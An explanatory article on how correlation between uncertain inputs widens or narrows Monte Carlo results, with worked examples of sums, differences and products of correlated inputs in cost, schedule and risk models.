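# How correlation between uncertain inputs widens or narrows the results of a Monte Carlo model

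## What a Monte Carlo model assumes about how its inputs move together

A Monte Carlo model runs a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to show how uncertain the answer is. Engineers, health economists and forecasters use it when they don't know the exact inputs but can say which values are likely. The method originated at Los Alamos in the 1940s. According to the TU Delft textbook chapter *Monte Carlo simulations for uncertainty propagation*, Stanislaw Ulam had the idea while thinking about card games, John von Neumann and Nicholas Metropolis developed the early algorithms, and the name refers to the casino in Monaco.

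The output is a distribution of results, and people mostly read it for its width, such as how large the cost overrun could get or how early the event might come. That width depends on how uncertain each input is and on whether the inputs tend to be high together, or one high when another is low. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, judged this dependence between inputs to be perhaps just as important as the uncertainty in each one, and found that theorists and practitioners had given it considerably less attention.

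### A model with two inputs

Take a building project with two stages. Design takes between 9 and 19 weeks and construction between 17.5 and 42.5 weeks, with every value in each range equally likely. The model adds the two. An analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a marginal distribution for each input, which is the distribution of that input taken by itself, ignoring the other. Here these are the two flat ranges.
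2. Draw one design time and one construction time at random.
3. Add them and store the total.
4. Repeat, say 10,000 times.
5. Sort the totals and read off percentiles. The 500th-lowest total is the 5th percentile and the 9,500th is the 95th.

If the analyst makes the two draws separately, the 5th percentile is near 31.5 weeks and the 95th is near 56.5. More draws make the results steadier, but they won't correct a mistake in step 2. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it.

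Drawing the inputs separately in step 2 implicitly assumes that they are independent, so a long design stage does not change the probabilities for construction. The marginals do not imply this. They give the probability that design runs past 18 weeks and the probability that construction runs past 40, but not the probability that both happen in the same project. That depends on the joint distribution, which describes how likely each combination of input values is. Infinitely many joint distributions fit the same two marginals. Independence is the one in which the probability of a combination equals the product of the separate probabilities.

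In the first stage of the method described in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to Monte Carlo methods for measurement, the analyst assigns separate distributions to independent inputs and a joint distribution to those that are not independent. Iskandar (2026) argues in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that independence is a substantive assumption the analyst has to defend, rather than a default.

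### The same draws, paired three ways

Five draws are enough to show why the pairing of inputs matters. The table uses the same five design times and five construction times throughout (all in weeks) and changes only how they are paired.

| Design | Construction, sorted together | Total | Construction, sorted oppositely | Total | Construction, shuffled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
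| 12 | 25 | 37 | 35 | 47 | 40 | 52 |
| 14 | 30 | 44 | 30 | 44 | 30 | 44 |
| 16 | 35 | 51 | 25 | 41 | 20 | 36 |
| 18 | 40 | 58 | 20 | 38 | 35 | 53 |
| **Mean:** 14 | 30 | 44 | 30 | 44 | 30 | 44 |
| **Standard deviation:** 2.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

Taken one at a time, the inputs look the same in all three models, and the average total is 44 weeks in each. But the totals run from 30 to 58 weeks in the first pairing, from 38 to 50 in the second and from 35 to 53 in the third. The ranges differ because Monte Carlo simulation calculates each draw separately, so the spread of a sum depends on which values occur in the same draw, as the National Research Council explains in *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000).

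Sorting both columns in the same order produces perfect positive dependence ("comonotonic"), in which both inputs are always at the same percentile of their marginal distributions. Sorting them in opposite orders produces perfect negative dependence ("countermonotonic"), in which one input is at percentile p whenever the other is at 100 − p. The shuffled column can only imitate independence, because with five rows a design time of 12 still always comes with a construction time of 40. Its correlation is exactly zero, though most shuffles of five rows would leave some accidental correlation.

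### Putting a number on dependence

Two inputs are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities for the other. The most common way to measure dependence starts from the covariance, the average product of the two inputs' deviations from their means. In the first row of the sorted-together pairing, design is 4 weeks below its mean and construction is 10 weeks below, so the product is +40. The five products average 20 in that pairing, −20 in the opposite pairing and 0 in the shuffled one.

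A covariance of 20 is hard to interpret because it depends on the units (it would be 980 in days). Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations removes the units and gives the correlation, ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. The three pairings have correlations of 1, −1 and 0.

Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list before doing the same calculation, so it depends on the order of the values but not on how far apart they are. If the longest construction time in the shuffled column were 140 weeks instead of 40, the ranks would not change and the rank correlation would still be 0, but the ordinary correlation would drop to −0.31.

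The difference matters most for quantities that are uncertain by a factor, such as a cost that might turn out three times higher or three times lower than expected. Analysts often give these a lognormal distribution, in which the quantity is always positive and its logarithm follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The standard deviation of that logarithm, called the log standard deviation, measures the distribution's width and can be interpreted only if the base is known. In base 10, one unit is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A base-10 log standard deviation of 0.5 therefore means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the median by about 3.2, and a 90% interval runs from about 0.15 to 6.6 times the median. In natural logs, the same spread has a log standard deviation of 1.15, because a factor of ten is 2.303 natural-log units.

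If two lognormal inputs have natural-log standard deviations of 1 and 2 and perfect positive dependence, their logs and their ranks both have a correlation of 1, but their correlation in natural units is only 0.67. Under perfect negative dependence, the correlation in natural units is −0.09. An analyst who computed −0.09 from data in natural units might well dismiss the relation as negligible, even though it is as strong as those marginals allow. Analysts should therefore always state whether a correlation is in natural units or in logs.

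A copula, the function that joins given marginals into a joint distribution, fully describes the dependence between inputs. A single correlation coefficient leaves part of that dependence unspecified because, as Ferson and colleagues stress, many joint distributions share the same marginals and the same correlation.

### Measuring width

"Wider" can mean several things. The standard deviation uses every result and weights distant ones heavily. An 80% or 90% interval is the range between two percentiles, usually the 10th and 90th or the 5th and 95th. The exceedance probability is the probability that the output is above a stated threshold, which is often what a decision turns on. For the building project one can work out all of these exactly, with the full ranges in place of the five draws:

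| Total time in weeks | Independent | Perfect positive | Perfect negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 7.8 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| 80% interval | 33.6 to 54.4 | 30.0 to 58.0 | 38.0 to 50.0 |
| 90% interval | 31.5 to 56.5 | 28.3 to 59.8 | 37.3 to 50.8 |
| Probability of more than 45 weeks | 46% | 47% | 43% |
| Probability of more than 56.5 weeks | 5% | 14% | 0% |

A useful summary is the width ratio, which is the output's standard deviation under the stated dependence divided by its standard deviation under independence (in logs, when the output is a product). Here it is 1.30 for perfect positive dependence and 0.56 for perfect negative dependence. But under perfect positive dependence the 80% interval grows by 34% and the 90% interval by 26%, while the shortest and longest possible totals stay the same. The effect on exceedance probabilities varies even more. The choice of assumption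 barely changes the probability of exceeding 45 weeks, but it nearly triples the probability of exceeding 56.5 weeks, which would matter to a client with a penalty clause at that point.

The chance of a low result can also change while the correlation and the standard deviation stay nearly the same. Ferson and colleagues took two inputs that each take whole-number values from 1 to 25 with equal probability, and paired them in ten different patterns, all with a correlation of zero or very close to it. The standard deviation of the sum was practically the same for all ten patterns, but the chance of a sum below 14 ranged from zero to almost 30%, compared with 12.5% when the inputs are independent.

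Another weakness of the standard deviation is that some distributions do not have one. The OIML guide gives the Cauchy distribution as an example and notes that one can always obtain an interval. Intervals need some care too, because more than one can hold 95% of the probability. For one lopsided distribution in the guide, the 95% interval that cuts off equal probability at each end is 1.76 units long, and the shortest is 1.69.

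Whichever measure an analyst picks, comparing two dependence assumptions requires enough draws that random error doesn't hide the difference between them. Iskandar illustrates his method with a model of the expected loss from importing a herd of animals after testing only ten of them for disease. Four of his scenarios use the same precise marginals and the same dependence in their ordinary Monte Carlo runs, so their medians should agree. They range from 1.378 to 1.432 million, presumably because of sampling noise. The median with every input independent was 1.434 million, which is too close to that range to tell whether dependence changed the median.

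### Why inputs are dependent at all

Inputs often share a cause. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration, humidity and a common manufacturing history among the causes that can make several components of a system fail at once. In the building project, the shared cause might be a shortage of engineers, which would slow both stages. Some inputs also depend on each other because of how they are defined. If several shares have to add up to a fixed total, one can grow only if the sum of the others shrinks.

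Dependence can also come from estimation. When an analyst fits a straight line to points that lie well to the right of zero, an error that makes the slope too steep will also make the intercept too low. The true slope and intercept are fixed numbers, but the analyst's uncertainties about them are strongly negatively correlated. The same applies to other parameters estimated from one study. In the herd model, Iskandar treats the test's sensitivity (how often it catches a diseased animal) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy one) as dependent because both are properties of the same test, and sets the correlation parameter of their copula at −0.85 in one scenario.

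Errors in the inputs can also be correlated because one person estimated them all. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for an older model of how AI might come to automate the economy, describes the inputs as sampled "according to Tom Davidson's beliefs". It is not unusual for a whole set of parameters to rest on one researcher's judgment. But someone who is generally too optimistic about technology will probably underestimate the difficulty of the task and overestimate the pace of progress. If one guess is too optimistic, the others are more likely to be too optimistic as well, even if nothing in the outside world connects the quantities.

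The strength of the dependence is still hard to estimate, which is a large part of why modelers so often assume independence. *Parametric probabilistic approach for cumulative fatigue damage using double linear damage rule* (2024), an engineering study, treats its inputs as independent because information about covariances is difficult to obtain. But a lack of data on a covariance is not evidence that it is zero. Ferson and colleagues report that many risk analysts assume independence even when they know it is false, for reasons that include mathematical convenience and laziness. They suggest that perfect dependence would be a better guess than independence for inputs such as the mass and surface area of a mixed set of components.

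The analyst's choice of which quantities to draw also affects how the inputs move together. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, draws all the parameters independently from triangular distributions. Two of the quantities in the equations, α and ζ, are still dependent, as METR points out. The model draws their sum, between 0.8 and 1, and α's share of that sum, between 0.12 and 0.35, and then computes α and ζ from the two. With a sum of 0.9, increasing the share from 0.12 to 0.35 raises α from 0.108 to 0.315 and lowers ζ from 0.792 to 0.585. Drawing α and ζ independently over the same ranges would have allowed combinations that the chosen parameters rule out, such as both being near the top of their ranges.

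## Sums and differences

When a model adds its inputs, as in the building project, a formula gives the exact effect of correlation on the width of the result. The formula is for the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, which equals the square of the standard deviation.

Call the inputs X and Y, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. In any single draw, the sum misses its own mean by (X − μ₁) + (Y − μ₂). The square of that is

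(X − μ₁)² + (Y − μ₂)² + 2(X − μ₁)(Y − μ₂)

Now average over all the draws. The first term becomes σ₁² and the second σ₂². The third becomes twice the covariance, which is 2ρσ₁σ₂ by the definition of ρ. So

Var(X + Y) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

The five draws from the building project can be used to check the formula. Design has a variance of 8 and construction a variance of 50, and the covariances in the three pairings were 20, −20 and 0. The formula gives variances of 98, 18 and 58 for the total, and their square roots are the standard deviations in the table: 9.9, 4.2 and 7.6 weeks. The formula works for marginals of any shape, but it doesn't determine the shape of the total's tails.

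The mean of the sum is μ₁ + μ₂ whatever ρ is. Re-pairing the draws changes which values share a row but not the average of each column, and the average total is the sum of the column averages. The median can shift a little, and the outer percentiles usually shift more. In an airframe example from *Correlation between Cost Elements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to cost estimating, adding a 90% correlation between related costs raised the median from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion. The 80th percentile rose by $24 million, less than 1% of the total. Even a very high correlation may therefore change a budget only slightly if the separate costs are fairly certain.

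### More than two inputs

Many models weight their inputs, for instance by multiplying hours by a fixed wage before adding them up. If the output is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ, the same steps give

Var = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the first sum runs over the inputs and the second over every pair of them. Koellner (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, derived the unweighted version for project costs and checked it by simulation. He used three costs, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a correlation of 0.25 between each pair. The variances add up to 300 and the covariance terms to 150, which makes the standard deviation 21.2, or 7.07% of the total. A Monte Carlo run of 10,000 draws gave 7.10%.

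The formula becomes much simpler if all n inputs have weight 1, the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ with each other. There are then n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, since each pair counts twice:

Var = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independence would give nσ². Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives the width ratio, √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

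| Number of inputs | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.35 | 3.16 |
| 30 | 1.57 | 2.61 | 3.94 | 5.48 |
| 100 | 2.44 | 4.56 | 7.11 | 10.00 |

A correlation of 0.2 barely widens the total of two inputs, but it makes the total of ten inputs two-thirds wider. Smart (2014) calculates in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* that, with 100 inputs, assuming independence understates the standard deviation by 78%.

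The effect grows with the number of inputs because the number of covariance terms grows much faster than the number of variance terms. Ten inputs have 10 variances and 90 covariances. If two of the ten had a correlation of 1 and all the other pairs were uncorrelated, the total's variance would rise from 10σ² to 12σ², for a width ratio of only 1.10. A correlation of 0.022 between every pair, too small to notice in a scatter plot, would raise the variance by about the same amount. An analyst who models the one obvious correlation and sets the rest to zero may therefore leave out most of the effect.

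A shared cause tends to produce small correlations across a whole set of inputs. *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods* (van Dorp and Duffey, 1999) gives the example of four painters who each paint one outside wall of a house. Bad weather slows all four. If a model samples each painter separately, it can put one in the rain and another in the sun, and the effect of the weather partly cancels, which it wouldn't on a real day.

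Suppose such a cause accounts for a fraction ρ of each input's variance and the rest is independent. The shared parts add in full, so their sum has a standard deviation of nσ√ρ. The independent parts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only σ√(n(1 − ρ)). For ten inputs and ρ = 0.2, the shared parts contribute 20σ² to the total's variance and the independent parts contribute 8σ². Weather that explains a fifth of the variance in each of ten jobs therefore explains 71% of the variance in their total.

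The shared cause correlates the durations only if the analyst is still uncertain about it. If the painters knew the weather in advance, van Dorp and Duffey would treat the four durations as independent. Something similar may explain a result in *Analytical and Approximate Variance of Total Project Cost*. The paper found that assuming independence considerably underestimated the variance of total cost. But the assumption became reasonably accurate after the analysis took account of estimators' professional judgment, which absorbed most of the correlation.

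Estimating every correlation separately is rarely practical. van Dorp and Duffey note that 100 activities require a matrix of 10,000 entries, and even the 4,950 different numbers that remain after allowing for symmetry are more than any engineer will supply. Cost analysts therefore often use a single default value. Smart traces the common choice of 0.2 to Steve Book, who picked it because the error from assuming independence grows more slowly above that point.

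Smart then looked for the default correlation that would give the smallest average error if every true correlation between 0 and 1 were equally likely. For very large models he got 0.25 when he measured the error as a percentage of the true standard deviation, but 0.63 when he measured it as a percentage of the assumed one. With plain differences he got 0.5. The recommended default therefore depends heavily on the error measure, and also on the assumption that all these correlations are equally likely, which is not based on data.

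The case against assuming zero correlation is stronger than the case for any of these numbers. Both Smart and Harris (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, call zero the wrong choice. If 100 costs have a true correlation of 0.6, assuming 0.2 makes the standard deviation of their total 41% too small, while assuming zero makes it 87% too small. GAO advises analysts to enter a nominal correlation rather than none, and cites a US defense and NASA handbook that recommends 0.3. GAO also tells them to check first how much correlation the model already contains. For example, if the model computes training costs as a percentage of hardware costs, the two will move together even if the analyst enters no correlation between them.

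### Averages and false precision

People often average several estimates in the hope that the errors will cancel. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so for inputs with equal spread and a common correlation

Var(average) = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second part shrinks toward zero but the first part stays the same, so for any positive ρ the standard deviation of the average falls toward σ√ρ and never goes below it. At ρ = 0.2, that limit is 0.45σ. The standard deviation is 0.53σ with ten inputs and 0.46σ with a hundred. If the analyst had assumed independence, the model would have given 0.32σ and 0.10σ, respectively.

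Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of sources has the same correlation ρ, n sources are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten sources at ρ = 0.2 that number is 3.6, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, or 5, however many sources one adds. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes from this kind of result that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, although how much experts agree varies a lot by field.

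The same arithmetic applies when a forecaster splits one quantity into parts, estimates each and adds them up. Koellner split his three costs into six, keeping the total at 300, the standard deviation of each part at 10% of its mean and the correlation at 0.25. The total's standard deviation fell from 7.07% to 6.12%, although the split added no information about the project. The six parts would need a correlation of 0.40 to give the original 7.07%.

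Modeling choices can combine to produce a larger difference in spread. Koellner also built two models of the same project, both with a total of 300 and parts uncertain by 10%. The model with three parts and correlations of 0.5 had a standard deviation of 8.7% of the total, while the one with six independent parts had a standard deviation of 4.1%. He calls the general problem "Over Sharpening the Pencil" and gives the example of an aircraft still in early development. An estimate that counts the screws looks more accurate than one based on similar aircraft, but the aircraft hasn't yet been designed in enough detail to count them.

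Rules of thumb for correlation can make this worse. The US Air Force handbook that Koellner uses suggests correlations of 0.5 to 0.75 for two to four elements, but only 0.1 to 0.25 for twenty or more. If the parts are equal and the analyst uses the middle of each range, the total's relative standard deviation is 85% of a single part's with four parts and 47% with twenty. Part of that narrowing may be justified if the detailed work turned up new information. Otherwise, each small part should have a larger relative uncertainty than the big part it came from. Koellner's simulations assume that smaller parts have less relative uncertainty, because a narrower scope is easier to estimate. He acknowledges that this assumption accounts for some of the narrowing he finds.

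A forecaster can check for this problem by calculating the average correlation that the result implies. Suppose a model reports 9% uncertainty for the total of twenty equal parts, each uncertain by 30%. The ratio of the two uncertainties is 0.3, and solving the formula for ρ gives an average correlation of about 0.04. The 9% is therefore plausible only if a correlation of 0.04 is plausible for those parts.

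### Why ten inputs cannot all oppose one another

So far the correlations have been positive. Negative ones narrow a sum, but there's a limit to how negative they can all be at once. A variance can't be less than zero, so 1 + (n − 1)ρ can't be either, and therefore

ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1)

The most negative correlation that every pair of inputs can share is −1 for two inputs, which allows them to cancel completely, but −0.5 for three and only −0.11 for ten. With three inputs, if A and C both tend to be high when B is low, then A and C tend to be high together, which prevents all three pairs from having a strong negative correlation.

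Pinelis (2022), in *What Intraclass Covariance Structures Can Symmetric Bernoulli Random Variables Have?*, proves the same bound with matrix algebra and shows that some set of inputs achieves each correlation down to the limit. But particular marginal distributions can tighten the bound. For fair coin flips, Pinelis finds that an even number of coins can have a common correlation as low as −1/(n − 1), while an odd number can't go below −1/n. With three coins, at least two always match, so the probability of a match can't be below one-third for every pair. The lowest common correlation is therefore −0.33 instead of −0.5.

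At this limit, the sum doesn't vary. For example, if ten budget shares must add up to 100% and have equal spreads and a common correlation, that correlation is −1/9, or about −0.11. Ten inputs with equal spreads can also cancel as five pairs, with perfect negative correlation within each pair and none between pairs. The average correlation over all 45 possible pairs is then −5/45, which is also −1/9.

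This matters when an analyst enters correlations one at a time. Even a modest-looking ρ of −0.3 between every pair of ten inputs would, by the formula, give the total a variance of −17σ², so no joint distribution fits. More complicated sets of correlations can be inconsistent in ways that are harder to spot. van Dorp and Duffey report that the correlation matrices engineers estimate generally fail the test for consistency, so software has to replace each one with the nearest matrix that passes.

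### Comparing two options

For a difference, Y has a weight of −1, so the covariance term changes sign:

Var(X − Y) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Positive correlation therefore narrows the spread of a difference, as the National Research Council notes alongside its formula for sums. This is useful when choosing between two options that depend on some of the same uncertain inputs.

Suppose a city is choosing between two bridge designs with expected costs of $100 million and $110 million. Both need the same amount of steel, and uncertainty in the steel price contributes a standard deviation of $8 million to each cost. Each design also has independent uncertainties with a combined standard deviation of $6 million. The cost of each bridge therefore has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = $10 million, and the correlation between the two costs is 8²/10² = 0.64.

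If the analyst simulates the designs separately, the difference in cost has a standard deviation of $14.1 million. But some of those draws compare one bridge at a high steel price with the other at a low one, although the city will face only one steel price. Using the same steel price for both designs in each draw cancels the uncertainty from steel, leaving a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²) = $8.5 million. If the costs are normally distributed, the probability that the design with the lower expected cost is cheaper rises from 76% to 88%, halving the chance of picking the wrong bridge.

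If the city built both, the same correlation would instead widen the spread of the combined cost, raising its standard deviation from $14.1 million under independence to $18.1 million.

A shared input doesn't always cancel out completely. If the second design used twice as much steel, the difference would still include as much steel uncertainty as the first design has on its own. Its standard deviation would be $11.7 million, still well below the $19.8 million from separate draws. If a high value of the shared input hurts one option and helps the other, the correlation is negative and separate draws understate the uncertainty in the difference. Energy prices could have this effect in a comparison between a power station and a factory that buys power. The safest procedure is to run both options on the same draws of whatever they share, which handles all these cases without the need to estimate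 a correlation.

### When one input is much wider than the rest

The width ratios in the table assumed equal spreads. With two inputs of unequal spread, write r for the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller. The width ratio of the sum is then

√(1 + 2ρr/(1 + r²))

At ρ = 0.5, the sum of two inputs with equal standard deviations has a standard deviation 1.22 times its value under independence. If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the ratio is only 1.09, because the variance is 26 under independence and the covariance term adds just 5. Even perfect positive correlation would raise the ratio only to 1.18. The wide input accounts for most of the total's spread, so the narrow one can't add much however strongly the two are correlated. In a weighted sum, the relevant spreads are the weighted ones, wσ, since an input with a huge range and a tiny weight hardly affects the output.

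In small models it may then be better to spend time on the widest input than on the correlations. When Koellner doubled the standard deviation of one of his three costs, the total's standard deviation rose by 37%. Setting all the correlations to zero lowered it by 18%.

A single wide input does less to limit the effect of correlation among narrow inputs when there are many of them. Suppose one input has a standard deviation of 5 and 25 others each have a standard deviation of 1. If all are independent, the 25 narrow inputs together contribute the same variance as the wide one, for a total of 50. If the narrow inputs have correlations of 0.2 with each other and none with the wide one, their combined variance rises from 25 to 145, and the total variance rises from 50 to 170. The width ratio is 1.84, and most of the variance now comes from inputs that each contribute little on their own. The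 same calculation applies to models that multiply their inputs, because logarithms turn products into sums.

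## Products and log-space covariance

Suppose a model multiplies two positive inputs, X and Y. The logarithm of the product is ln X + ln Y, so the variance formula for sums applies to the logs:

Var(ln XY) = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the log standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between ln X and ln Y. The formula works for marginals of any shape, as long as the inputs are always positive and their logs have finite variance. The width ratios for sums also apply to products, as does the limit on how negative a shared correlation can be, provided every standard deviation and correlation is calculated from the logs.

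A log standard deviation, converted back to the original units, becomes a factor to multiply and divide by rather than an amount to add and subtract. The practical guide *Analyzing lognormal data* calls this factor the geometric standard deviation.

The covariance term therefore multiplies one end of the interval by a factor and divides the other end by the same factor. That factor depends on how uncertain the inputs are as well as on ρ. With two equally uncertain inputs and ρ = 0.5, correlation always widens the interval in log space by a factor of 1.22. If each input has a natural-log standard deviation of 0.1, or roughly 10%, this raises the ratio of the product's 95th percentile to its median by 5%. If each input is uncertain by a factor of 3.2, the ratio rises by 83%.

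Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) similarly report in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* that correlation has little effect on the main part of the distribution unless both the correlation and the variances are large. They added, multiplied and divided pairs of inputs with normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions, and found that correlation had much the same effect in every combination as with lognormals.

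### A product of three factors

An example model estimates the cost of cleaning up leaks from a network of old pipelines by multiplying the number of leaks, the litres lost per leak and the cleanup cost per litre. Each factor is lognormal with a base-10 log standard deviation of 0.5, and the product of the three medians is $10 million. The factors could well be correlated, for example if neglected pipes leak more often and lose more oil each time.

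Each factor has a log variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The three variances add up to 0.75, and each of the three pairs adds 2ρ × 0.25. The log variance of the cost is therefore 0.75 + 1.5ρ. If the factors are jointly lognormal, which means that their logs follow a joint normal distribution, the log of the cost is normal and everything else follows from its standard deviation:

| Correlation between each pair, in logs | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
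|---|---|---|---|
| Log standard deviation of the cost (base 10) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| Span of the 90% interval, in OOM | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5th percentile | $980,000 | $380,000 | $97,000 |
| 95th percentile | $102 million | $266 million | $1.03 billion |
| Probability of more than 10 times the median | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| Probability of more than 1,000 times the median | 0.00005% | 0.03% | 0.7% |

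Going from independence to ρ = 0.5 multiplies the 95th percentile by 3.9 and divides the 5th by 3.9. On the log scale, the range between them becomes only 1.41 times as wide. A cost overrun of ten times the median becomes 1.7 times as likely, while one of a thousand times becomes about 27 times as likely. The factor of 27 depends heavily on the assumption that the logs are jointly normal, since other joint distributions with the same correlations can have quite different tails.

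Under independence, a simulation of 10,000 draws would produce only about three results above a thousand times the median, too few to estimate the probability of such results reliably. But the analyst doesn't need to simulate this model, because a desk calculator is enough for a multiplicative model with lognormal uncertainties, as Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*. When the full model is too complicated for that, a simplified version with a known answer is still a good test of whether the software handles correlations as intended.

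### The median, the mean and the width

In the pipeline model, the median cost is $10 million at every correlation, because the log of the cost is normal and centred on the sum of the three average logs, which doesn't depend on ρ. But the mean of a lognormal quantity is exp(s²/2) times its median, where s is the standard deviation of its natural log, so a wider distribution has a higher mean even if the median is the same.

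Each pair of factors adds 2ρs₁s₂ to the log variance of the product. The exponent of the mean includes half the log variance, so correlation multiplies the mean by exp(ρs₁s₂) for each pair. *Separate Universe calibration of the dependence of halo bias on cosmic web* (2020), a cosmology paper, derives the mean of a product of two correlated lognormals in an appendix, which gives the same factor.

The calculation needs natural logs, in which each pipeline factor has a standard deviation of 1.15. At ρ = 0.5, each pair of factors multiplies the mean by exp(0.5 × 1.15²) = 1.94, and the three pairs together multiply it by about 7.3. The expected cost is $73 million under independence, $533 million at ρ = 0.5, and $27 million at ρ = −0.25. An analyst who mistakenly entered the base-10 standard deviations of 0.5 would multiply the mean by 1.5 instead of 7.3. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*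 (2015) shows that the correlation is the same in either base, because changing the base rescales the covariance and the product of the standard deviations by the same factor.

Correlation can change the mean of a product, though never that of a sum. Someone who wrongly assumed independence in the pipeline model would get the median right but the expected cost wrong by a factor of seven. That error would matter to an insurer setting a premium or a government weighing expected costs against benefits.

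Positive correlation also makes the mean harder to interpret and to estimate by simulation. The mean is at the 84th percentile of the cost under independence and at the 92nd at ρ = 0.5, where the most expensive 8% of outcomes account for 92% of the expected cost. At that correlation, the average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of 53% of the true mean, compared with 7% under independence. Two runs of the same model could easily produce estimates of the expected cost that differ by a factor of two, while giving nearly the same median.

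When the factors are not jointly lognormal, correlation can change the median of their product. The geometric mean still stays the same for any marginals, because it is the exponential of the average log, which correlation doesn't affect. Suppose the yield of each of two manufacturing steps is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The median overall yield is 18.7% if the two are independent and 25% under perfect positive dependence, while the geometric mean is 13.5% either way.

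### Means and variances in natural units

Logs are not always available. A profit margin can be negative and a rainfall total can be zero, and neither has a logarithm in those cases. For the mean of a product there is an exact rule that works for any two inputs with finite variances:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, write each input as its mean plus a deviation. If a is the deviation of X and b is the deviation of Y, the product is (μ₁ + a)(μ₂ + b) = μ₁μ₂ + μ₁b + μ₂a + ab. Deviations average to zero, so the two middle terms average to zero as well, and the average of ab is the covariance. The mean of the product is therefore μ₁μ₂ plus the covariance of X and Y.

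For example, a café might get either 100 or 300 customers a day, with average spending of either $10 or $30 per customer. If the two values of each quantity are equally likely, the means are 200 customers and $20, and the standard deviations are 100 and $10. If the busy days are also the high-spending days, the covariance is 100 × 10 = 1,000.

| Daily revenue | Independent | Both high together | One high, the other low |
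|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | $1,000, $3,000 (twice), $9,000 | $1,000, $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Mean | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Standard deviation | $3,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Geometric mean | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The exact variance takes more work. Goodman derived it in *On the Exact Variance of Products* (1960), and Bohrnstedt and Goldberger reached the same result by squaring the deviation of the product from its mean and averaging. With C for the covariance,

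Var(XY) = μ₁²σ₂² + μ₂²σ₁² + 2μ₁μ₂C + E[a²b²] + 2μ₁E[ab²] + 2μ₂E[a²b] − C²

When the café's customers and spending are high together, the terms are 4, 4, 8, 1, 0, 0 and −1 million. They add up to a variance of 16 million, whose square root is the $4,000 in the table. The terms that average products of three or four deviations depend on the shape of the joint distribution, so the means, variances and covariance alone don't determine the variance of the product. If customers and spending followed a joint normal distribution with the same means, variances and covariance, the variance of the product would be 18 million.

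For independent inputs, the formula shortens to

Var(XY) = μ₁²σ₂² + μ₂²σ₁² + σ₁²σ₂²

A common approximation drops the last term. Goodman showed that this always understates the variance of a product of independent inputs, and that the error depends on their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For the café, where both coefficients are 0.5, the approximation gives 8 million instead of 9 million. It would understate the variance by only 0.5% if both coefficients were 0.1, and by 58% for two of the factors in the pipeline model, which have coefficients of 1.66.

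Bohrnstedt and Goldberger showed that the short formula also holds without full independence, as long as the mean and variance of one input are the same at every value of the other. Zero correlation alone is not enough. Suppose café spending is always $20 on a quiet day but equally likely to be about $6 or $34 on a busy one. Spending still has a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $10, and its correlation with the number of customers is zero. But the standard deviation of revenue is about $3,600 instead of $3,000, because spending is uncertain only when there are more customers to multiply it. If spending were uncertain only on quiet days, the standard deviation of revenue would be about $2,200.

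The variance of a product depends on averages of products of the factors' deviations, and the number of these averages grows quickly as factors are added. *Variance of the Product of n Random Variables* (Kurdi and Nadarajah, 2025) derives identities for any number of dependent inputs, but an analyst would still have to supply all the averages. The variance of the product's log requires only the standard deviation of each factor's log and the correlation between each pair of logs.

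Variance in natural units is also a poor measure of width when the factors are very uncertain. In the pipeline model, the standard deviation of the cost is about $530 million when the factors are independent and $28 billion at ρ = 0.5, which is 54 times as large. Almost all of that increase comes from extremely rare outcomes. The 95th percentile rises only from $266 million to $1.03 billion, and the mean minus one standard deviation is negative in both cases.

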